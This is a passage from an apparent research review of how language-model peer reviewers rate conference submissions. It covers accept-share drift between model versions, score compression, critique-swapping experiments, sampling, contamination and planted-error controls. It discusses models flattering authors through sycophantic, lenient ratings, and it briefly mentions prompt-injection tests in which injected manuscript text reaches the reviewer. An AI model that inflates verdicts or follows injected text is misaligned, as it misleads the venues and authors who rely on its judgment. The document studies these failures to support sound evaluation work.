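With 24 papers, the standard error of an accept share can reach ten points, so the differences among models at 4, 8 and 12% mean very little. Guo therefore repeated the Opus and Gemini comparisons on randomly drawn submissions, under a plan written and timestamped before the models reviewed them. The plan's threshold was a fall of at least 25 points in the accept share. On 183 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%, with 95 papers moving from acceptance to rejection and none moving the other way. On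 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%, with 32 papers moving from acceptance to rejection and none moving the other way. Running any of these four models twice on the same 22 to 24 papers changed between one and five verdicts, so random variation in output cannot explain such large falls. The two Gemini models may differ in size as well as generation, since Flash is Google's name for its lighter models.

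Several current models are stricter than the human reviewers. Fourteen of the twenty models accepted 17% or less of papers on which 31% of the human reviews were favourable. Opus 5.5 accepted 10% of the random papers, while 23.6% of all human reviews that year were favourable. Excessive strictness is as much an error as leniency. ICLR (2026) reports that the conference accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in its previous round. At a venue with that rate, a reviewer that accepts 4% of papers can recommend at most 15% of the ones the venue accepts, even if it ranks them perfectly.

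The two Opus versions agree much more on how the papers rank than on which to accept. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at about 0.9, so the newer version reordered some papers, but most of the change was in how strict it was.

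The size of the fall also depends on the papers. Opus 4.6 accepted only 28% of the ICLR 2026 papers that it did not claim to recognize, and on the 21 that neither Opus version claimed to recognize, the gap between the two versions was 14 points. This agrees with Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, who found Opus 4.6 no more generous than humans to rejected ICLR 2026 papers. Opus 4.6 thus looked well calibrated on the 2026 submissions but very lenient on the 2027 ones, partly because all five models tested on both sets placed the 2027 papers 9 to 20 percentile points higher. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to almost every paper it placed above the 42nd percentile, so a modest rise carried many papers over the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of strong and weak papers.

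Guo's study is a single-author preprint, and every review used one venue's form. Guo ran each company's models through that company's own client, at one reasoning-effort setting, and used only papers with a public preprint, which had somewhat higher human ratings than the rest. The falls on the random papers are too large for these limitations to explain, but the figures for most of the other models are only indicative. Guo has registered tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

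A new model version can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score research proposals derived from machine-learning submissions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 did, which is closer to a gain in discrimination than to a change in severity. Because the study used proposals rather than full papers, the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to conference reviewing.

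### Almost every rating is a 2 or a 3

Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews of the 24 papers. Human reviewers did so in 60 of 72, or 83%, so the four-point form also leads people toward the middle scores, though much less strongly. In a larger batch, four of the newest models gave a 1 or a 4 in 1.8% of their reviews, compared with 19.9% for humans.

This score compression helps explain how one update could move the accept share so far. Opus 4.6 gave 18 of 22 papers a 3, and Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers a 2. When a model gives nearly every paper the same rating, and that rating is just above the acceptance threshold, a one-point drop changes nearly every verdict from accept to reject.

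Like the two GPT models described earlier, Opus 5.5 gave low ratings to award-winning papers, with a 1 or a 2 for 7 of the 12 it did not recognize. Four models reviewed the same 12 award papers, and half of those papers got a 1 or a 2 from all four. Some of these models could distinguish papers by quality better than their ratings show. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol rated an accepted paper above a rejected one 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Using the model's percentiles instead of its ratings raised this to 66%. For GPT-6 Astra, the same change raised it from 51% to 72%.

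Other models' scores cluster on the lenient side. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two models three groups of manuscripts: clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances, which human reviewers had rated 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8 on average. When the models saw only the text, both gave every group an average score between 7.0 and 7.2. Explicit criteria may help spread the scores. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), a Qwen3 model's ratings bunched together without guidelines and spread more naturally with the NeurIPS guidelines.

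### Changing the prompt and the client

Guo's prompt might have caused the drift, if newer model versions respond more strongly to its warning against inflated scores. Guo tested this in three ways on the 24 papers. One version of the prompt left out the calibration sentence. Another replaced it with a statement that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and an instruction to give roughly the top 30% a 3 or a 4. The client, Claude Code, puts its own general instructions (the system prompt) before every request, and in the third test Guo replaced these with a single line.

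| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap on the same papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 points |
| No calibration sentence | 95% | 21% | 74 points |
| 30% acceptance rate stated | 92% | 12% | 79 points |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 points |

Stating the acceptance rate widened the gap. It had almost no effect on Opus 4.6, which accepted 92% of the papers with the rate in its prompt and 95% with no guidance. A stated limit of 25% likewise had little effect on most of the lenient models Keuper tested.

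The one-line system prompt, which has nothing to do with reviewing, lowered Opus 4.6's accept share by 25 points but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The two versions' accept shares still differed by 43 points. The two Gemini versions also differed widely when Guo removed the calibration sentence, with accept shares of 92% and 29%.

### Swapping critiques between versions

A reviewer could become stricter by finding more fault with papers or by giving lower ratings for the same faults. To separate these, Guo took the reviews that two model versions had written of the same papers and removed every score and every sentence about acceptance, rejection or a recommendation. The remaining critiques contained a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. Each version then rated both sets of critiques in fresh sessions that included neither the papers nor the identity of the version that had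 written each critique.

The table below shows the accept shares for 79 papers reviewed by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, with the share from the original reviews in the last column.

| | Critique rated by Opus 4.6 | Critique rated by Opus 5.5 | Writer's original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique written by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% | 65% |
| Critique written by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The original reviews differ by 51 points, and Guo splits this total into three terms.

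The *critique term* measures the effect of replacing the old critique with the new one. With Opus 4.6 as the scorer, the accept share falls by 28 points, and with Opus 5.5 it falls by 42. The average is −35 points.

The *scorer term* measures the effect of changing which model version rates a given critique. Opus 5.5's accept share is 21 points higher than Opus 4.6's on the old critiques and 7 points higher on the new ones. The average difference is +14 points, so the newer version scored critiques on their own more leniently.

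The *verdict term* compares each version's original verdicts with its ratings of its own stripped critiques. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of the papers in its original reviews and 28% when rating its stripped critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points, a change of −30 points.

Together they make up the total: −35 + 14 − 30 = −51.

The verdict term may include more than generosity. Opus 4.6 had access to the paper when it wrote its original review, so its verdict may rest partly on merits that its critique did not mention. Guo therefore repeated the experiment on 22 of the papers and let the scorer read the paper as well.

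| 22 papers | Critique | Scorer | Verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer sees only the critique | −47 | +17 | −39 | −68 |
| Scorer also sees the paper | −36 | −14 | −18 | −68 |

The rows add up to the total, apart from rounding. When the scorer can also read the paper, the verdict term shrinks by about half. Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of these papers from its critiques alone, 64% from the critique and paper together, and 82% in its original reviews. Most of what looked like unexplained generosity was therefore a response to the paper. The scorer term also changes sign, because Opus 5.5 is harsher than Opus 4.6 about the same critique once it can read the paper. The effect of the critique remains large in both designs.

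Guo checked that effect in two further ways. When GPT-6.1 Sol rated the 79 pairs of critiques, the critique term was again −35 points, so the effect does not depend on Opus models judging their own writing. GPT-6 Astra then rewrote every critique in neutral language, keeping each technical point but dropping words such as "serious" and "excellent". The term was still −24. By this measure, tone accounts for about a third of the effect, and most of the rest presumably comes from the technical points. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the longer lists to be only slightly less accurate, finding support in the papers for 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. However, a real weakness can still be trivial, and the experiment does not separate the number of weaknesses from their importance.

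The results for other companies' models are less uniform. When the scorer saw only the critiques, they accounted for 51 points of Gemini's 71-point fall. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose original accept shares were 29% and 4%, the critique term was only −4 points. But these models accepted at most 8% of papers from either version's critiques, so there was almost no room for a fall. When the scorer also saw the paper, the critique term for the GPT models was −21 points.

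### What might make a model lenient

Mild critiques have the strongest experimental support as a source of leniency, because Guo changed the critique and held the scorer fixed. Other evidence suggests how critiques end up too mild. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted logical flaws in papers and found that the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. A reviewer that overlooks a flaw has no reason to mark the paper down for it. The experiment measured what the reviews contained, not how many papers the models accepted. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that scores reviews on several dimensions, found that human reviews differed between papers later accepted and those later rejected, whereas LLM reviews applied nearly the same standard to both.

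Sometimes a model's review identifies the problem but describes it gently. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) examined articles that human experts had scored low and LLMs had not. In several cases both had pointed to limited significance and weak methods, but the models used a more positive tone. The study suggests that the models had trouble discounting the favourable way authors present their own work. This interpretation rests on selected cases, but a related experiment supports it. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Guo, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues found that confident phrasing raises LLM review scores.

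Another possibility is that the critique is severe enough but the rating doesn't reflect it. *When Critiques Do Not Change Decisions* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports, in Guo's summary, that an LLM reviewer can state serious weaknesses and still score a paper above the decision threshold. GPT-5 seems to have done something similar at ICLR 2026, where it listed many concerns but gave high ratings. Guo's verdict term gives this explanation some experimental support. Even with the paper in view, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate was 18 points higher in its original reviews than when scored from its own critiques, while Opus 5.5 showed no such difference. However, the comparison covers only 22 papers, and for the GPT pair the verdict term changed from −21 to +9 when the scorer could see the paper.

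Mistral Small 3.2, a model that Zhang and Yang tested, is the clearest case of a rating that doesn't match its critique. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written justifications were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The model could evidently tell the proposals apart, but it failed when turning its assessment into a number.

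The verdict can also influence the critique. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, gave a Claude reviewer a calibrated estimate of each paper's chance of acceptance. The estimate corrected the reviewer's lean toward acceptance, and the reviewer then wrote more criticisms, especially about novelty. A mild critique may therefore result partly from a favourable verdict the model had already reached. Guo's swaps show that critiques affect ratings, but cannot show why the older version wrote milder ones.

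Explanations for that usually begin with training. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Verma suggests that the preferences of developers and raters shape how a model reviews. If raters tend to like agreeable answers, the model may learn to be agreeable in general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. For a small amount of training, their result reduces to

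change in rate of agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *p* is how often the model agreed before this training, β is the strength of the training, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting the user. Agreement increases if raters' preferences have made *r*₁ larger than *r*₀. It hardly changes if the model already agreed almost always or almost never, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. Such reward gaps were common in the paper's computational experiments and shifted the models' behaviour.

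This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiments did not involve peer review. A review prompt usually expresses no opinion of the paper, so the model has no user's belief to agree with unless it treats the paper's claims as one. If the strict models of late 2026 were also trained on human preferences, as is usual, then such training need not produce a lenient reviewer. A direct test would have one model review the same papers before and after this training, but neither Verma nor Shapira and colleagues ran one.

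Verma and Landrum looked for an explanation in the models' apparent values. They gave their six OpenAI models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a psychological survey in which people rate how much they resemble short descriptions. All six models emphasized concern for others and openness to change, and gave less weight to tradition, security and personal success. Verma and Landrum argue that these values fit poorly with peer review. Their evidence is at most correlational, since they did not alter a model's values and measure its verdicts again. The broad value profile also cannot explain why o3 and GPT-5 were much stricter than the other four models, since all six shared it.

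## Choosing the papers and the human verdicts to compare with

The share of papers that a language-model reviewer accepts varies so much with the model version, the prompt and the papers that published figures are a poor guide to how a particular reviewer will behave. Anyone who needs this share, for instance as the baseline for an injection test, has to measure it for their own reviewer. This requires a set of papers and a human verdict on each one.

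### Why the set needs rejected papers

Leniency shows up mainly on papers that deserve rejection. If the sample contains only accepted papers, a model's accept share is its true-accept rate, and a perfect reviewer and one that accepts everything would both score 100%.

Average errors can mislead in the same way. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine freely downloadable models review papers from OpenReview, the site where ICLR and other conferences post submissions and reviews. The models missed the human rating by an average of 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers that humans had rated from 7 to 10, but by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated 3 or lower. A tester who sampled only highly rated papers would have concluded that the models were accurate. Akella and colleagues suspect sycophancy, but score compression would produce the same pattern, since the models'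 average scores all lay between 7.6 and 9.0.

Rejected papers are hard to obtain. For *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu checked which submissions conferences make public on OpenReview. ICLR releases its rejected submissions, NeurIPS and (since 2025) ICML do so only if the authors agree, and COLM, a language-modelling conference, releases none. Authors who agree presumably think better of their rejected papers than those who refuse, so the public NeurIPS and ICML rejections may be stronger than rejected papers in general. These limits help explain why so much of the evidence comes from ICLR.

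Preprints are not a good substitute. Guo found a matching preprint on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, for only 29% of the ICLR 2027 submissions tried. In the random search, the matched papers had a mean human rating of 2.19 on the four-point scale, against 2.01 for the rest, and came from a somewhat different mix of research areas. arXiv also doesn't record rejections, so Konan, Liu and Liu label a preprint an "implied reject" if it uses a conference's template but doesn't appear in the proceedings. Some of these papers were probably never submitted, and others may have been accepted under a new title. Good papers in the rejected group make a reviewer's false-accept rate look higher than it is.

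### Random and stratified samples

A random sample of a venue's submissions is the simplest choice, because its accept share estimates the share for the whole venue. But at a venue with a 30% base rate, a sample of a hundred papers includes only about thirty accepted ones, so the estimate of the true-accept rate is imprecise. In a *stratified sample*, the tester divides the submissions into groups and draws a fixed number at random from each. A sample of half accepted and half rejected papers measures the reviewer's accept rate on each group about equally well, but its overall accept share estimates the share for a venue that accepts half its submissions.

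The equation for the accept share corrects this. Suppose a model has a true-accept rate of 95% and a false-accept rate of 60%.

| | Accepted papers only | Half accepted, half rejected | Venue with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accepted papers | 1.00 × 95% = 95% | 0.50 × 95% = 47.5% | 0.30 × 95% = 28.5% |
| From rejected papers | 0% | 0.50 × 60% = 30% | 0.70 × 60% = 42% |
| Accept share | 95% | 77.5% | 70.5% |

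So the same model could be reported as accepting 95%, 77.5% or 70.5% of papers. One can also make the correction by weighting each paper by its group's share of the venue divided by the group's share of the sample. Here an accepted paper has a weight of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 and a rejected one has a weight of 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4. The same method works for more than two groups.

Reweighting requires a separate acceptance rate for each group. GPT-5-mini's 82% in the test by Zhu and colleagues is a pooled figure for a roughly even split. If the model accepted all the papers that ICLR did and 64% of the rest, it would accept 75% of papers at a venue that accepts 30%. If it accepted both groups equally often, it would still accept 82%. The pooled figure alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

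The base rate used for the weights must also be calculated from the same kind of papers as the sample. For example, leaving out withdrawn papers raises ICLR's base rate by about eight points, which would shift the accept share of the model in the table by about three points.

Konan, Liu and Liu tested whether reweighting works in practice. They measured how accurately their models predicted acceptance on sets split evenly between accepted and rejected papers, reweighted the results to the natural acceptance rate, and measured accuracy on sets with the natural mix. In four comparisons, the reweighted and measured accuracies differed by 0.3 to 3.1 points, so the method seems reliable enough when both samples come from the same pool.

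Weighting cannot restore papers that the sample leaves out. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi grouped ICLR 2026 papers by mean human rating into those below 4.5, those from 5.0 to 6.5, and those at 6.5 or more. Papers between 4.5 and 5.0 are missing, so the results cannot give an exact accept share for ICLR. Overrepresenting very strong and very weak papers also makes ranking look easier. In Guo's stratified sample of 24 papers, one human reviewer's ratings correlated at 0.33 with the mean of the other two. The correlation fell to 0.25 when the papers were weighted to match ICLR.

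### Which human verdict to use

The final decision matters most to authors, and it is a plain yes or no. But the chairs make it after the authors have replied and revised the paper, and they have a limited number of places to fill. The decision also depends partly on which committee judges the paper, since committees disagree. Konan, Liu and Liu estimate from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment that even the best possible predictor would match only about 80% of decisions on a set split evenly between accepted and rejected papers. They treat this as a rough guide, since it depends on one experiment and an assumed distribution of acceptance chances. Still, a model that agrees with 70% of decisions may be doing better than it appears. *PaperScorer*, which they trained for this task, reached 68% on ICLR papers.

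The mean of the initial human ratings is closer to what a model's review measures, because the reviewers, like the model, had not yet seen the authors' reply. But the tester has to choose the accept threshold, and the conference itself never used a mean rating as a verdict. Reviewers can normally change their ratings after the reply, so a tester should save the initial ratings before then. Guo collected the ICLR 2027 ratings one day after their release. How much the ratings change later depends on the year. At ICLR 2026, the organizers cut the discussion short and reviewers could not raise their scores. The scores of accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.44 points that year, compared with 1.50 to 2.58 in the five other years that Konan, Liu and Liu examined.

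Single human reviews suit a comparison of severity but are too noisy to show reliably which papers the model should have accepted. Guo used single reviews without treating any of them as the truth. For each paper with three human reviews, Guo set one aside at random and compared both the model and the set-aside reviewer with the mean of the other two. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking correlated with this reference at 0.44 and the human's at 0.23. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, against 0.14 for the human. The uncertainty intervals for all three differences include zero, so the models' advantage could be due to chance.

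Later outcomes, such as citations, don't depend on the opinions of three or four reviewers, but a model could predict them without judging papers well. Akella and colleagues found that citations over five years correlated at 0.14 with human ratings and at 0.21 with ratings from their best model, gpt-oss-120b. This doesn't show that the model is the better judge, because it may favour conventional work, which often attracts citations. Its ratings correlated at −0.21 with an index of how disruptive a paper proved to be, compared with −0.09 for human ratings. A paper with five years of citations is also old enough for the model to have read about its success during training.

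A model's verdicts can also be compared with whether each paper was later published. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) did this for finance and accounting papers, using published papers that had all appeared after the model's training ended. However, a paper can remain unpublished for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as its authors giving up or the journal being slow. Later outcomes also have no natural accept threshold. They can help show whether a model ranks papers sensibly, but not whether it accepts too many.

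For a baseline measurement, the initial human reviews are usually the best reference for severity, and their mean score is the reference for which papers deserved acceptance. The final decision is a useful second check, and it is necessary if the model is meant to predict that decision.

### Revised manuscripts and AI-assisted reviews

The model may read a different version of a paper from the one the human reviewers judged. For ICLR 2026, Alharbi found that the public file of an accepted paper is the camera-ready version, prepared after acceptance, because OpenReview restricts earlier versions to the authors and organizers. A search of the Internet Archive recovered the reviewed versions of only 16 accepted papers. Rejected papers have no camera-ready version. Using the public files therefore means comparing improved versions of accepted papers with unimproved or less improved versions of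 rejected ones, which can raise the model's true-accept rate and make it look better at telling the two groups apart.

The final version of a paper can also reveal the decision. In the public ICLR 2024 files, Konan, Liu and Liu found visible author names in 99.7% of accepted papers and 0.4% of rejected ones, and acknowledgements in 74% of accepted papers and 2% of rejected ones. Removing the names did not solve the problem for a model given images of the pages, because the layout had changed too. They excluded ICLR 2024 from their data. For ICLR 2026, they had downloaded the papers before the camera-ready versions replaced them, which is the safest approach for anyone who can plan ahead.

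Keuper's 1,000 papers came from ICLR 2024. If he used the public files, about a third of them were final versions, which may have raised his accept shares somewhat. But final versions cannot explain the highest shares, because a model that accepted 94% of that sample must also have accepted about nine in ten of the rejected papers.

Some of the human verdicts may come partly from language models. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with a model's help. Guo cites a survey at ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of reviewers under a no-LLM policy admitted using an LLM. If models are lenient, such reviews can raise the human accept share and make a model reviewer's leniency harder to detect. For example, if models wrote a fifth of the reviews and favoured accepting 80% of papers, while people favoured accepting 30%,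 the apparent human accept share would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

A tester could avoid most AI-assisted reviews by using papers reviewed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but current models may have been trained on the decisions about those papers. For recent papers, the practical course is to report the estimated share of AI-assisted reviews and, if a detection tool is available, repeat the comparison without the reviews it flags. The tool will make mistakes, but a large change in the result would suggest that AI-assisted reviews are affecting the comparison.

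### When the model already knows the paper

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included material from the test. In peer review, this material could be the decision itself, or enough discussion of a paper for the model to know it became famous.

Guo tested for this by giving models only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers (15 orals, 15 posters, 15 rejections and 15 withdrawals), in fresh sessions with no web access. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of the papers and named a first author for 27, all correctly. It recognized none of 20 invented titles, so it was not simply reporting that it recognized every title. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24 of the real papers, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognized none.

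Opus 5.5 recognized 18 of the 30 accepted papers (orals and posters) but only 10 of the 30 rejected or withdrawn ones. Removing every recognized paper would leave 12 accepted papers and 20 others, lowering the acceptance base rate from 50% to 37.5%. The tester would then have to reweight the remaining papers, and the removed papers would probably be the best known.

A model can recognize a paper without remembering its decision. Konan, Liu and Liu found that GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the decisions for many ICLR papers, but after correcting for its tendency to answer "accept", they found that these claims were no better than chance. Its predictions were right for 58% of the papers it claimed to remember and 65% of the others, so memory doesn't seem to have improved this model's predictions.

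The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are stranger. Guo's review form asked whether the model recognized the paper, and among 39 decided ICLR 2026 papers Opus 4.6 answered yes for 11. It accepted all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that the authors had withdrawn. To calculate how many acceptances to expect, Guo used the model's accept share on papers of the same kind that it did not claim to recognize:

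| | Papers marked as recognized | Accept share on the others | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals | 4 | 3 of 4 | 3.0 |
| Posters | 3 | 2 of 5 | 1.2 |
| Rejections with a mean rating of 5 or more | 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Withdrawals | 1 | 2 of 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11 | | 5.1 |

Guo estimates the probability of 11 acceptances at 0.0006, after accounting for the small numbers these shares are based on. Opus 5.5 marked 14 papers as recognized and accepted 5, the expected number.

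Opus 4.6 probably did not remember the papers it claimed to recognize. In the title test it recognized only one paper of 60. It also claimed to recognize 19 ICLR 2027 submissions whose preprints first appeared three to nine months after its release, and it accepted 15 of them. A good impression of a paper may have caused both the claim and the acceptance. Whatever the cause, a tester should report results with and without the reviews that claim recognition, because removing them lowers the model's accept share, from 48% to 28% across all the ICLR 2026 papers that Opus 4.6 reviewed.

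The best way to keep a model from having seen the decisions is to use papers decided after its training ended, or to store its reviews before the decisions come out. Such a set soon goes out of date, since the next model version may have a later training cutoff. Using new papers can also change the result for other reasons. On 1,000 random ICLR 2027 submissions, the two GPT models ranked papers first posted from July 2026 onward about five percentile points higher than older ones with the same human ratings.

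If only older papers are available, the tester can test for contamination by asking the model about each title in a fresh session, with invented titles included as a check. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms based on published papers, treats a positive answer as a sign of familiarity, not as proof that the model used what it remembered. A negative answer does not rule out contamination either. The tester can also ask the model to continue a known text, but Sunkavalli tried this on exam essays, with newly written essays as controls, and considers it a weak detector.

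Registering the analysis in advance guards against a tester picking the most striking comparison after seeing the results. Guo's timestamped plans define what will count as success against the ICLR 2027 decisions. Under these plans, a model's ranking is comparable to a single human's initial score if its chance of placing an accepted paper above a rejected one is within five percentage points of the human's, and better or worse if the difference is at least ten points.

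### Papers that should fail

Some tests need no human verdict because the tester knows that the paper is defective. Usually, the tester plants an error in a real paper and checks whether the reviewer finds it.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 manuscripts. The errors were numbers in the abstract that contradicted the results, reversed conclusions, and wrong descriptions of figures. Alharbi left the evidence against each altered statement in the paper, so a careful reader could catch the error. Pixtral Large, which was also one of the two reviewers, marked the reviews against an answer key and gave credit only when a review identified both the location and the nature of the problem. Alharbi checked 63 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

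The two reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Both models also gave clear rejections about the same high scores as clear acceptances, although the study does not show a causal link between the high scores and how little the models checked. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never received.

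Newer models do much better, but they differ widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints posted after the training cutoffs of all the models they used. They also had each AI reviewer read a clean copy, to count false alarms. The models found the following shares of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line set of instructions.

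| | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 reached 81.1% with the detailed prompt. Most systems tested raised false alarms less than 10% of the time.

Such figures depend heavily on how difficult the errors are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a first set of errors in psychology papers that was too easy to be useful because the models immediately did so well on it. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 harder errors, each of which invalidated a key claim, and the best model, GPT-5, located only 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned 27% of 115 planted logical errors.

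Planted errors are less exposed to contamination than human verdicts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a reviewer cannot look up a newly invented error. A model that remembers the original paper might still notice the change, so recent papers are still safer.

These studies mostly measure whether a model finds an error, not whether it rejects the paper. A test for acceptance bias should have the model rate a clean and a flawed copy of each paper, using errors serious enough to overturn the main claim, and count how many flawed copies it accepts. The clean copies are essential because a model that rejects nearly everything would pass a test made up only of flawed papers. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gave 23 of Guo's 24 papers a weak rejection. Award-winning papers could serve as controls that the model should accept, but they are often too well known. Fable 5.2 recognized 13 of the 23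 that Guo tested it on.

An older kind of control removes most of the paper. In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested three GPT-4o-based reviewing systems on whole papers, papers cut off after the introduction, and titles alone. All three systems rated the truncated papers nearly as high as the whole ones. AgentReview, for example, gave whole papers an average of 5.82, truncated papers 5.76 and titles 4.83. The ratings therefore hardly depended on the methods and results. The experiment doesn't show that the systems accepted incomplete papers, because none of the averages reached ICLR's threshold of 6. However, LLM reviewers have given accepting scores to entirely fabricated papers.

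### Judging someone else's sample

Before relying on a published accept share, a reader can check the following:

- The number of rejected papers. If there are none, the figure is only a true-accept rate.
- The sample's base rate. If it differs from the venue's, look for separate results on accepted and rejected papers and recalculate the accept share. Without them, the figure applies only to a similar mixture.
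- How the papers entered the sample. A requirement such as a public preprint or the authors' consent may favour stronger papers, and a gap between rating groups leaves part of the venue out.
- The human verdict and its date. A decision, an initial mean and a single review can each give a different standard for the same papers.
- The manuscript version. Accepted and rejected papers should come from the same stage of review, with no names or formatting that reveal the outcome.
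- The training cutoff of every model, not just the oldest. If the decisions came earlier, look for title probes with invented titles and for results without the recognized papers.
- Any flawed papers used as controls. They need clean copies beside them and errors that would justify rejection.

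## Running the reviewer as it will be used

The tester must next decide how to run the model on the papers. Two tests in late 2026 gave four of the same models submissions to ICLR 2027 and found quite different accept shares. One was Guo's comparison of twenty models. The other, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), studied whether a paper's statement about its authors' use of AI affects its rating. The figures below are for papers stating that their authors had used no AI.

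| | Guo | Leysen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 24, from three rating groups | 150, drawn at random |
| Input | Main text without references | PDF |
| Rating scale | Four values (ICLR 2027) | Six values (based on ICLR 2026) |
| Answer | Written review, then rating | Rating alone |
| Reasoning effort | High or very high | Low |
| Accept share, Gemini 4 Argon | 33% | 80% |
| Accept share, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 96% |
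| Accept share, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 17% |
| Accept share, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 7% |

Guo's papers had better human reviews than the average submission, so the choice of papers probably doesn't explain why Guo's accept shares are lower. Nobody can tell which of the other differences explains it, because they were all present at once. An accept share is therefore a property of a *configuration*, meaning a model version together with its prompt, review form, settings and surrounding software.

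### Model, client and input

Tests should use the configuration whose verdicts people will rely on. A conference with its own reviewing system should test the whole system. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) found that the system AAAI built for its 2026 conference was significantly better at catching planted errors than the underlying language model alone. If people give papers to a chatbot, the test should use the chatbot's default model and settings.

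Developers often offer a model both under a fixed version name and under an alias such as "latest", which points to the current version. The alias may be closer to what users get, but the version behind it can change during a test, so a fixed name is safer for a baseline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade answers against set criteria, used an alias in its main runs and did not log which version answered. A further 2,250 requests on the same day all went to one version, so a change during the main runs is unlikely. The tester should record both the version requested and the version that answered, though this isn't always possible. Guo could log the answering model for OpenAI and Anthropic but only the requested one for Google.

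Changing the system prompt of the client, the program that passes the paper to the model, moved one model's accept share by 25 points in Guo's test. Clients also change often, and Guo lists two versions of OpenAI's client for reviews that took eight days. Calling the model through its programming interface lets the tester control the system prompt, but doesn't reproduce what a chatbot user gets. The record should include the client's version, any visible system prompt, and any tools the model can use. Guo turned web search off. If the deployed reviewer will search the web, the baseline should allow it too, but then the papers must not have public decisions that the model could find.

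Keuper converted every PDF to text with one parser, so all ten models received the same input, including those that could not open a PDF. Leysen and colleagues gave their language models the PDF itself, which avoids conversion errors but lets each provider process the file in its own way. The parser matters even more in an injection test, because Keuper found that only some parsers passed the injected text on to the model. The tester should therefore use the same parser for clean and injected runs and keep the text it produces.

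Leaving out references and appendices may matter less. When Guo restored them, only one of 68 ratings from three models changed. But those models gave nearly every paper a 2, so the test was not sensitive.

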